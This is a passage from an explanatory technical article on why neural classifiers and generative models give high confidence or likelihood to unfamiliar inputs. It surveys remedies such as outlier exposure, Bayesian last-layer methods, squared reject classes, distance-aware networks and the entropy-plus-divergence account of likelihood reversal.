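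In most of these tests, the true classes stay the same and only their appearance changes, so the results are weaker evidence about inputs from entirely new classes. The Amazon result is also weaker than it looks, because Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model got wrong, and wrong predictions tend to be less confident anyway. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured high confidences on noise, which shows that predictions can drift towards the constant but stop well short of it.

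The constant can also be a confident prediction. If 95% of the scans in a training set are healthy, a classifier that falls back on the class proportions will predict with 95% confidence that an unfamiliar scan is healthy.

Kang and colleagues explain the drift in terms of an input's *features*, the values that the hidden layers compute from it. After training, a layer's weight matrix amplifies some directions strongly and others hardly at all, and the features of training inputs lie mostly in the amplified directions. For example, if a layer multiplies one direction by 3 and a perpendicular one by 0.1, a feature vector of length 1 comes out with length 3 if it points in the first direction and 0.1 if it points in the second. Unfamiliar inputs have more of their features in the weak directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the *biases*, the constants that each layer adds,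 dominate the output.

Experiments tested these steps in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with rotated digits and noisy photographs as the unfamiliar inputs. In the later layers, the signal shrank as rotation or noise increased. Setting the features in a late layer to zero, so that only the biases remained, gave an output close to the best constant prediction. The trends were similar in a larger ImageNet network, and in smaller networks with layer normalization, batch normalization or neither.

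Some of the networks predicted a number together with its variance, and this variance grew as the inputs became less familiar. That fits a drift towards the best constant prediction, whose variance is large because it has to cover all the training labels. Outputs shrinking towards zero would also make a classifier less confident, but would not explain the growing variance.

The supporting theory is weaker than the measurements. Kang and colleagues proved that, for deep, wide ReLU networks trained to convergence, the output is small if the features of unfamiliar inputs fall outside a very narrow set of directions. The claim that these features do fall outside those directions is a hypothesis, but the measurements make it plausible.

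There were also exceptions. Digits altered slightly to cause errors (*adversarial* inputs) produced larger features than normal digits, and their predictions were further from the constant. In the age-prediction network, blurred faces followed the pattern, but faces speckled with *impulse noise* got predicted ages that were higher and further from the constant. Kang and colleagues guess that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

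### Scaling and corruption have opposite effects

Xu and colleagues found that the predictions of ReLU networks continue in straight lines outside the training range, without returning towards an average. This seems hard to reconcile with a drift towards a constant. Their networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, and extrapolated linear functions reliably only when the training data covered all directions.

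The difference lies mainly in how the inputs leave the training data. Xu and colleagues moved them outwards, so they got larger. Rotating a digit or blurring a face changes the pattern of pixel values but not much their overall size. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, by Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), has a formula that helps to separate the two cases. If z is the vector of features in the last hidden layer and wₖ the weight vector of class k, then, leaving out the bias,

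logit of class k = ‖wₖ‖ ‖z‖ cos θₖ,

where θₖ is the angle between z and wₖ. The angles determine which classes the features favour. The length ‖z‖ multiplies every logit, so halving it has the same effect as a temperature of 2.

Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually makes ‖z‖ grow in proportion, while the angles between z and the class vectors approach fixed values. Corrupting the input usually shortens z and often turns it away from all the class vectors. Both effects can occur in the same network. The networks in Kang and colleagues' proof, which assumes inputs of length at most 1, have no biases in their hidden layers, so multiplying an input by 10 also multiplies the logits by 10. If a corrupted image produces a logit gap of 0.5 between two classes, for a confidence of 62%, the same image multiplied by 10 produces a gap of 5 and a confidence of 99.3%. This is why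 noise that gets moderate confidence inside the box can get near-certain predictions a little way outside it.

Training also affects the length of the logit vector. Once a classifier gets its training examples right, scaling up all the logits lowers its loss further. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) observed in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that the logit vector keeps getting longer during training, and they blame this for abnormally high confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This growth could explain why confidence on unfamiliar images is often high even when it is lower than on familiar ones.

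### The familiarity hypothesis

Real unfamiliar images often contain something the network has learned to respond to. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that classifiers detect new kinds of object mainly by the absence of familiar features, not by the presence of new ones. Their main score is the largest logit, and they treat a low value as a sign of novelty. Suppose a network has features for fur, whiskers and wheels. A jellyfish activates none of them, so every logit is low. The network has no feature for tentacles, because nothing in training required one.

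In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images from those classes activated about ten last-layer features above a chosen threshold, while images from the other four activated about six. To find out which features were missing, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and blurred the object in each test picture. A feature whose activation fell must have depended on the object rather than the background. They then traced the drop in the largest logit for pictures of seven other kinds of object back to individual features. For the picture with the lowest score, the total drop was about 7.5, of which 6.2 came from features that respond to a familiar object and count in favour of the class. Across all 857 pictures, these features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

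The hypothesis implies that hiding a familiar object makes it look novel. The largest logit separated clear pictures of known objects from pictures of new ones with an AUROC of 0.67. Blurring the known objects reduced this to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

Two other predictions also held, but other explanations could account for them. On CIFAR-10, the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.60 for a score based on distance in feature space, but the distance score could do badly for other reasons. Training on 80 additional classes from CIFAR-100 raised the AUROC for ten known classes from 0.76 to 0.89, as one might expect from almost any theory in which more varied data produce better features.

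Lowering all the logits by the same amount reduces the largest logit but doesn't change confidence. In practice the two scores performed similarly, with AUROCs of 0.883 and 0.878 on CIFAR-10. So confidence should be low when an image activates few familiar features, or activates those of several classes about equally, and high when it strongly activates the features of one class. Dietterich and Guyer point out that a picture of a dog next to an unknown animal should get a confident "dog". A new class that closely resembles a known one should also get high confidence, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

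Fooling images fit the same account. Many contain a feature that distinguishes the class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball, or blue and orange for a starfish. Some repeat the feature many times, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed the extra copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. The speckled faces may be another case, if the network did respond to noise as it does to wrinkles.

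Pearce and colleagues compared the possible causes of confident errors on standard image benchmarks, where pixel values stay within their normal range. They found that the errors came less from extrapolation than from overlap, where unfamiliar images produce last-layer features similar to those of the training images. When features overlap, a score computed from them can't separate the two groups, whatever function turns the features into probabilities.

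The arrangement of the class vectors also matters. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three MNIST digits, with the last-layer weights either learned or frozen in various positions, and used FashionMNIST as the unfamiliar data. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but the AUROC was high only when the weights were learned or frozen at equal angles to one another. Equal angles leave a larger region of low confidence between the classes, and accuracy on the digits doesn't measure the size of that region.

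## Can a classifier be made to lose confidence far from its data?

Training does not reliably remove a ReLU network's high confidence as inputs move ever farther from the data, but it can lower confidence on images that a classifier might actually receive, which matters more for photographs. Other repairs change how the classifier computes its probabilities, and some of them provably lower confidence far from the data. A repair can lower confidence on realistic images without lowering it far from the data, or the reverse.

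### Training on unrelated images

The most direct repair is to include unfamiliar inputs in training and penalise confidence on them. Hein and colleagues did this with noise images and called the method *confidence enhancing data augmentation* (CEDA). The network minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ E[log maxₖ p(k | z)],

where the xᵢ are the N training images, the yᵢ are their labels, and z is a random noise image. The first term is the usual training loss. The second is the average logarithm of the confidence on noise, which is lowest when all classes get the same probability. Half of the noise images were training images with shuffled pixels and half had random pixel values. Hein and colleagues blurred them, so that neighbouring pixels had similar values, and then restored the contrast. They set λ to 1 and filled half of each training batch with noise.

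A network trained this way may be unconfident at the noise images it has seen and very confident right next to them. *Adversarial confidence enhancing training* (ACET) therefore penalises the highest confidence anywhere near a noise image:

(1/N) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ E[max over u of log maxₖ p(k | u)],

where u ranges over all images that differ from z by at most 0.3 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. An exact search would take too long, so at each training step 40 small steps of gradient ascent look for a confident u.

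Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used existing collections of data in place of noise. For a classifier with K classes, their method, *outlier exposure*, has the loss

E[−log p(y | x)] + λ E[−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x′)],

where x′ is an image from the outlier collection. The second term is the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities and a uniform distribution. Like the CEDA penalty, it is lowest for uniform probabilities, but it also depends on the classes below the top one. With three classes, the probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) have the same CEDA penalty because the largest value is the same. The outlier exposure penalty is 1.16 for the first set and 2.77 for the second, against a minimum of 1.10.

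In the general form of outlier exposure, the second term can be any loss that suits the task. Salehi and colleagues note that the method also improved detection for density models and text. But someone has to collect the outliers, and they can't include every kind of input the classifier will meet. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich kept the training outliers separate from the test outliers, and report that what the models learned carried over to the test outliers.

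Hein and colleagues measured the mean confidence of their CIFAR-10 classifiers on several kinds of input:

| Test images | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms (from LSUN, a set of scenes) | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

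CEDA lowered the confidence on noise to 0.1, the minimum for ten classes, but small alterations to the noise raised it to 0.985. ACET kept the confidence on altered noise at 0.112, even though the search for alterations took 200 steps in the test and only 40 in training. ACET also lowered the confidence on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, from 0.800 to 0.263 without any house numbers in the training set, and FPR@95 fell from 78% to 12%.

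On CIFAR-100, however, ACET had no effect. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images are similar in structure to the training images. Their SVHN classifier, which reads house numbers, fits this pattern. Training it on noise with ACET lowered its confidence on photographs, from 0.732 to 0.435 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.722 to 0.148 on classrooms.

Neither method made much difference to accuracy on ordinary test images. The error rate changed by less than one percentage point on all four training sets.

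With ACET, scaling random noise far enough still produced 99.9% confidence, but the median factor needed rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST, from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 28.1 to 49.8 for SVHN. It stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. When the scaled noise was clipped to the valid pixel range, the share of images with more than 95% confidence was zero for MNIST and CIFAR-100, 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and 50.2% for SVHN, compared with at least 98.7% on every dataset under normal training. ACET therefore worked much better within the valid pixel range than outside it. Rashid and colleagues saw a similar pattern with outlier exposure on a toy problem with two inputs, where confidence first fell with distance from the data and then rose again.

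### The cost of real outliers

Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using natural images from a dataset called TIN-597 as the outliers. It improved the detection of most kinds of unfamiliar image, but not of MNIST digits, probably because digits look very different from natural images. It also lowered accuracy, including by more than 10% on images with a covariate shift, where only the appearance changes.

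This drawback is easy to miss if one looks only at detection scores. A classifier that learns to be uncertain about a wide range of photographs may also become uncertain about a distorted photograph of a cat, which it should recognise. The small changes in error that Hein and colleagues found don't contradict this, because they measured error only on ordinary test images, and blurred noise probably has less in common with a distorted photograph of a cat than natural photographs do.

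Rashid and colleagues report a result that seems more favourable to outlier exposure. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, classifiers trained with it had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy of the methods compared. Both findings can be true, because a classifier that is less accurate but also less confident can be well calibrated. If a person checks every uncertain case, lower confidence on corrupted images may be worth some loss of accuracy, but a system that acts on its own needs the accuracy.

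### Averaging over uncertain weights

A trained network has one value for each weight, although many other values would fit the training data almost as well. A *Bayesian* neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the class probabilities over that distribution. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that a Gaussian distribution over the weights can keep the confidence of a two-class ReLU classifier below one at any distance from the training data.

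With two classes, the classifier needs only one logit f, and the probability of the first class is sigmoid(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). Far out on a ray, the features in the last hidden layer grow in proportion to the distance d. The logit is a weighted sum of these features, so if the weights are Gaussian, the logit is also Gaussian, with a mean of about a·d and a variance of about b·d² for some constants a and b. To average the sigmoid over a Gaussian, Kristiadi and colleagues used a standard formula, the *probit approximation*:

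average probability ≈ sigmoid(mean / √(1 + π · variance / 8)).

Substituting the mean and variance gives

sigmoid(a·d / √(1 + πb·d²/8)).

As d grows, the 1 under the root becomes negligible and d cancels, which leaves

sigmoid(a / √(πb/8)).

For a = b = 1, this is sigmoid(1.60), or about 0.83. Confidence stays below one, but it doesn't return to 0.5 either.

The reason is the same as for an ensemble whose members disagree. Far from the data, nearly every network drawn from the distribution is certain, so the averaged confidence is the share of networks that agree with the majority. With a = b = 1, the logit is Gaussian with a mean one standard deviation above zero, so it is positive for 84% of the networks, close to the approximation's 0.83. The mean and standard deviation grow at the same rate, so this share no longer changes with distance.

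The weights of the last layer are enough for this result. If μ is the vector of their means and λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction, the limit is at most

sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)).

This upper bound isn't always useful. With ‖μ‖ = 10 and λ = 0.01, it is sigmoid(160), which is 1 for all practical purposes.

Kristiadi and colleagues obtained the Gaussian from a *Laplace approximation*, which centres it on the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the training loss. The method can be applied to a trained network without retraining. The probit formula divides the mean logit by a positive number, so with two classes it never changes the predicted class. Applied only to the last layer, the method took 1.7 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test set, against 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network. Two versions that covered all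 layers took 100 and 151 seconds.

The main setting is the *prior variance*, the variance assumed for the weights before any training data. A larger value lowers confidence far from the data, but also on familiar images. Kristiadi and colleagues chose it to give high confidence on familiar validation images and low confidence on random noise. To test the two-class result, they picked the two CIFAR-10 classes hardest to tell apart. On noise multiplied by 100, mean confidence fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, almost the minimum, but it also fell on ordinary test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

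The theorem doesn't cover more than two classes, so Kristiadi and colleagues tested that case by experiment, with noise multiplied by 2,000:

| Trained on | Confidence, ordinary network | Confidence, Laplace on last layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% |

The paper concludes that all the Bayesian methods performed well far from the data. This overstates how well the last-layer method did on MNIST, where it made almost no difference. One all-layer version lowered the figure to 55.6%.

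On real images, the method mainly lowered the confidence values and only slightly improved how well they separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, confidence on SVHN fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC for distinguishing SVHN from CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.958 to 0.964.

### Infinitely many extra features

Averaging over weights leaves some confidence far from the data because the standard deviation of the logit grows no faster than its mean. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) makes the standard deviation grow faster than the mean by adding ReLU units without limit as the input moves away from the data.

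Suppose a network with a single input x has a ReLU unit max(0, x − c) for every point c > 0, each with a small random weight of mean zero. Only the units with c below x are on, and each contributes a variance proportional to (x − c)². The total variance is therefore proportional to the integral of (x − c)² over c from 0 to x, which is x³/3. In an ordinary network, no new units switch on beyond some distance, so the variance grows only like x². Here, units keep switching on as x grows, which adds the extra factor of x.

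These units don't have to be built, because their sum is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions, whose variance has the simple formula above. Kristiadi and colleagues used a mirrored copy of the process for negative x and averaged the variances over the input's coordinates. The random weights have mean zero, so the mean logits don't change.

The table below shows the effect for a mean logit of d. The ordinary network has no variance, the Bayesian network has variance d², and the extended network has variance d² + 0.01d³.

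| Distance d | Ordinary | Bayesian | Extended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.829 | 0.818 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.756 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.618 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.540 |

For large d, the probit formula divides a mean proportional to d by a quantity proportional to d^1.5. The result shrinks like 1/√d, so confidence slowly tends to 0.5. The proof shows that for any number of classes K and any input other than the origin, every class probability tends to 1/K as d grows. It uses a multiclass version of the probit approximation and treats the network as linear in its weights, so the result is proved only for the approximate predictions.

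The extra variance is tiny near the origin, where the training data should lie after centring and scaling. This preserves the network's predictions on familiar inputs, but the basic version therefore does little for unfamiliar images within the normal range. Kristiadi and colleagues applied the same construction to the values in the hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie further from the training images than it does in pixel space. On CIFAR-10, FPR@95 averaged over five unfamiliar sets was 29.8% for the last-layer Laplace method and 29.6% with the extension. It fell to 24.2% when they also tuned the extension on noise images, but calibration on familiar images became slightly worse. They attribute this trade-off to each layer having only one number to control its extra variance. If unfamiliar inputs lie close to the training data, raising that number to add variance for them also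 adds variance for familiar inputs.

### More data can make Bayesian confidence worse

Bayesian uncertainty about the weights comes from limited data, so it should shrink as the training set grows. Li and colleagues therefore argue against using it to detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited data the weights would be known exactly, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

In the formula above, the limiting confidence can quickly approach 1 as the training set grows. Suppose that a stays at 1 and the variance b is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. If the limiting confidence is 0.83 at b = 1, ten times as many examples give b = 0.1 and a limit of 0.994, and a hundred times as many give b = 0.01 and a limit of 0.9999999.

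Li and colleagues tested the idea on a classifier that distinguished airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a last-layer Laplace approximation on features from a network trained on ImageNet. As they added training examples, the distribution over the weights narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of a network with fixed weights.

In principle, more training images need not reduce the uncertainty about every weight. If a feature is zero for every training image, the data provide no information about its weight, and the uncertainty about that weight remains however many images there are. An input that activates the feature could still get low confidence. But an unfamiliar image often activates the same features as familiar ones, and the network becomes more certain about the weights of those features as the number of training images grows.

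With the infinite-feature extension, confidence tends to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, as inputs move far from the training data. The variance the extension adds comes from the assumed prior, not the training data, so more data don't shrink it unless someone retunes it. The 1/K guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar images close to the training data.

### Adding a model of the inputs

Another way to lower confidence is to estimate how likely it is that an input came from the training distribution. Hein and colleagues considered adding a generative model to do this but thought it less promising, because such models had given high likelihoods to unfamiliar images. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019), Meinke and Hein nevertheless used densities to guarantee low confidence far from the data.

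As Rashid and colleagues describe it, the method trains a classifier together with two Gaussian mixtures, which are densities made of several Gaussian bumps. One mixture models the training inputs and the other models a set of outliers. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that x is familiar as

w(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x)).

The classifier's probabilities apply only if x is familiar. Otherwise, each of the K classes gets 1/K. The combined probability of class k is therefore

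w(x) · p(k | x) + (1 − w(x)) / K.

If the outlier density p_out is wider than p_in, w(x) tends to zero far from the data, and confidence tends to 1/K no matter what the classifier computes. Suppose there are ten classes and both densities are Gaussians with mean 0, with standard deviation 1 for p_in and 3 for p_out. Even if the classifier is completely certain everywhere, the combined confidence is 0.775 at x = 0, 0.147 at x = 3 and 0.10004 at x = 5. The value at the centre is low because the wider density also covers it, but this reduction quickly disappears as the number of dimensions grows.

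Confidence falls much faster here than in the infinite-feature extension, because Gaussian densities shrink exponentially in the square of the distance. The guarantee resembles the one for RBF networks, and it has the same weakness if the distance is measured between pixel values, since an unfamiliar photograph may be no further from the training images than they are from one another. For such photographs, low confidence has to come from the classifier's own training on outliers. Rashid and colleagues report that the method comes close to outlier exposure on standard benchmarks. They object that modelling the density of the inputs is harder than classifying them.

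### A class for everything else

A classifier with K classes can also have an extra class for inputs that belong to none of them. The theorem still applies to an ordinary extra class, because nothing ensures that this class gets the highest probability far from the data.

Rashid and colleagues changed the formula for the extra class so that it must eventually win. Let G(x) be the vector of features in the last hidden layer. The logit of an ordinary class is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The extra class has the logit

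w · G(x)² + b,

where the square applies to each feature separately and all the weights in w are positive. Along a ray, the features of a ReLU network grow in proportion to the distance t, so the ordinary logits grow at most like t while the extra logit grows like t². The probability of the extra class then tends to one along almost every ray. For other kinds of network, Rashid and colleagues proved a weaker result, that no ordinary class can have a probability that tends to one.

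The squared logit may exceed the ordinary logits only when t is large. If an ordinary class has the logit 2t and the extra class has the logit 0.01t², the ordinary class leads until t = 200. At t = 190 it still leads by 19, so the classifier is almost certain of the ordinary class. The size of the weights in w depends on training, so Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 varied images as outliers.

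They then compared several methods on two kinds of distant input. One was noise multiplied by 10,000, and the other was noise moved 10,000 units in a random direction, which also produces negative pixel values. A third test used six more realistic sets, including SVHN, CIFAR-100 and images of noise. These are the values of FPR@95 for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Scaled noise | Random direction | Six benchmark sets |
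| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal training | 100.0% | 99.7% | 51.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0% | 100.0% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20.0% | 40.0% | 5.7% |
| Squared extra class | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Gaussian mixture on features | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Outlier exposure greatly improved results on the benchmarks but not far from the training data. A Gaussian mixture fitted to the features of a normally trained network gave perfect results far from the data but poor ones on the benchmarks. The squared extra class did well in both settings.

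The ordinary extra class did just as well on the benchmarks but was unreliable far from the training data. Its 20% on scaled noise is an average over five training runs with an error of 20 points, which would result if four runs rejected every distant input and one accepted them all. Which class the network predicts far from the data seems to depend on chance differences between training runs, as the theorem would suggest.

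Li and colleagues are more sceptical about extra classes. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, since they are closer to the classes it was trained to recognise. They conclude that the method works only if the training outliers are very similar to those in use.

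But two kinds of outlier are a very small sample, and the benchmark results suggest that 300,000 varied images cover far more. On CIFAR-100, the squared extra class lowered the average FPR@95 from 77.2% to 25.9%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well a training set can cover the inputs a classifier will receive. The prospects for good coverage are fairly good for photographs from the internet. Li and colleagues give the example of autonomous driving, where unfamiliar inputs are certain to occur but differ each time. The squared logit doesn't solve this problem for images near the data, since its proof concerns only the limit.

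### Distances between features

A *distance-aware* network's uncertainty depends partly on how far an input is from the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the best-known example, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). SNGP replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so that the variance of the logits grows as an input's features move away from those of the training images. Each prediction takes one pass through the network, whereas an ensemble needs one pass per member, and computing the variance adds little to the running time.

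A later version of the work, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), argues that distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary are equally important sources of uncertainty. An ordinary classifier's confidence reflects only the distance from the boundary. In SNGP, as in the Bayesian networks above, the mean logit reflects the distance from the boundary, the variance reflects the distance from the data, and the final probability depends on both.

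A Gaussian process on the last layer isn't enough by itself to bring confidence down to that of a uniform prediction far from the data. Kristiadi and colleagues used noise multiplied by 2,000 to test deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of ordinary layers. For CIFAR-10, its mean confidence was 56.5%, compared with 98.7% for a normal network and 10% for a uniform prediction.

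One possible reason is that distances between features needn't match distances between inputs. Suppose each input has two coordinates and only the first matters for the class. The hidden layers may learn to discard the second. An input whose second coordinate is 1,000 times larger than any in the training set then has normal features, so the last layer can't detect that the input is unusual. Researchers call this *feature collapse*.

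SNGP counters it by limiting how much each hidden layer can stretch its input, a step called *spectral normalization*. This prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. In a residual network it can also prevent collapse. There each block computes x + g(x), and if g changes by at most c times the distance between two inputs, with c below 1, then

‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≥ (1 − c) ‖x − x′‖.

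The block can therefore shrink distances but not reduce them to zero. The bound weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

If a network preserved all differences in pixel space equally, it would treat a photograph shifted by two pixels as unfamiliar, even though a good classifier has to ignore many differences like this. But if it discarded too many differences, it would fail to detect inputs that really are unfamiliar. The network can't learn from the class labels which differences will matter for inputs it hasn't seen.

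Li and colleagues give an example of collapse in an ordinary network trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested on dogs. The network classified 95% of images from those three classes correctly, but the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely. A score based on distance from the training features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, because cats were the only animals in the training classes.

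Training on more varied data can lead a network to keep more of such differences, and Li and colleagues agree that it generally improves detection. To measure how much overlap remains, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of unfamiliar images. A real detector couldn't be trained this way because it wouldn't have the unfamiliar images. The largest model they tested was a DINOv2 vision transformer trained on images from across the internet. Even with its features, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult set of new classes. They call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better.

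## Why do generative models give some unfamiliar images a higher likelihood?

A density model can flag an unfamiliar image only if it gives that image a low density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues found that, for several pairs of datasets, the models gave unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones.

### The experiment

They trained one Glow model, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST. They then computed the likelihood each model gave to new images from its own dataset and to images of the same size from another dataset (SVHN for the CIFAR-10 model, MNIST for the FashionMNIST model). For comparison, they also trained Glow on SVHN and on MNIST.

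| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

Fewer bits per dimension means a higher likelihood, so the CIFAR-10 model gives SVHN images a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 images. The gap is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 dimensions, so the density of a typical SVHN image is higher by a factor of about 2³³⁰⁰. For the model trained on clothing, the gap in favour of handwritten digits is 1.125 bits per dimension, or about 880 bits per image.

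Several simple explanations fail. A few extreme images don't cause the gap, because the whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods lies to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram. Overfitting doesn't cause it either, since the model scored 3.386 on its training images, only slightly better than its 3.46 on the CIFAR-10 test images. Stopping earlier wouldn't have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. The model was smaller than the original Glow, but it wasn't unusually bad, since it produced good samples and its test score was close to the original's 3.35.

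Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with a PixelCNN and a VAE, on both pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on faces (CelebA) also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than faces. One trained on ImageNet gave SVHN a much higher likelihood than ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 a slightly higher one. But the effect disappeared when the researchers swapped the training and test datasets. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST.

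Other researchers found the reversal at about the same time. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) reported it in *WAIC, but Why?* for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and for models trained on FashionMNIST. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich saw it in a variant of PixelCNN.

Diffusion models can also give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood. These are a later kind of generative model that turns random noise into an image through many small denoising steps. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, trained one on CIFAR-10 and used a lower bound on its likelihood to distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN. The AUROC was 0.091, so in about 91% of pairs with one image from each dataset, the SVHN house number had the higher bound. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) also reports a reversal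 with a diffusion model on the same two datasets.

### Constant images and averaged models

Blank images had the highest likelihood. A uniform mid-grey image, with every value set to 128, scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, and an all-black image scored 0.339 under the FashionMNIST model. Random images scored 15.773 and 8.686 respectively, worse than the 8 bits of a uniform model. The likelihoods can therefore be used to detect some unfamiliar inputs, such as noise.

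Diffusion models also give some unfamiliar images a high likelihood. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for images with very high likelihoods under these models and found blurry pictures and, at some settings, cartoons, although the training sets contained no cartoons. All of these images had higher likelihoods than the models' ordinary samples.

Nalisnick and colleagues also trained five Glow models from different starting weights and averaged their likelihoods, hoping the models would disagree about unfamiliar images. The result was nearly identical to a single model's.

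This kind of averaging can do little because the average of five positive numbers is at least a fifth of the largest. The averaged likelihood of an image is therefore at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits below the highest of the five, which is negligible beside a gap of 3,300 bits. Even if four models gave an SVHN image a likelihood of practically zero, the fifth could keep the average high. In an ensemble of five classifiers, by contrast, one member can change the averaged probability by at most 0.2. Choi and colleagues had more success with WAIC, a score that subtracts a penalty for disagreement between the models.

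### Entropy plus divergence

A short identity shows how a model can give a higher likelihood to data it has never seen. Let p be the model's density and q the distribution of the images it is tested on. The average cost of an image, in bits, is the average of −log₂ p(x) over images from q. Adding and subtracting log₂ q(x) splits it in two:

E_q[−log₂ p(x)] = E_q[−log₂ q(x)] + E_q[log₂ (q(x) / p(x))] = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

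The first term, H(q), is the *entropy* of q, which is the average negative log-likelihood of the test images under a perfect model of q. It depends only on the test images. The second term is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from q to p, which is how much that average increases when p is used instead of the perfect model. It is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are the same.

Suppose a source emits the symbols A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and a model has learned these probabilities exactly. The table shows the model's average negative log-likelihood, in bits per symbol, for this source and two unfamiliar ones.

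| Source | Entropy | Divergence | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The training source | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Only A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All four equally often | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The source that emits only A differs most from the model, yet its output has the highest average log-likelihood under the model. Its symbols are so predictable that its low entropy outweighs its high divergence. Only the divergence measures how badly the model fits a source, but the average negative log-likelihood is the sum of the divergence and the entropy.

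Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use this identity to explain the reversal. They point out that the entropy is easy to overlook during training because it doesn't depend on the model's weights, which makes maximising likelihood equivalent to minimising the divergence. When a second dataset is compared with the training data, the entropies differ, so a higher likelihood no longer implies a smaller divergence.

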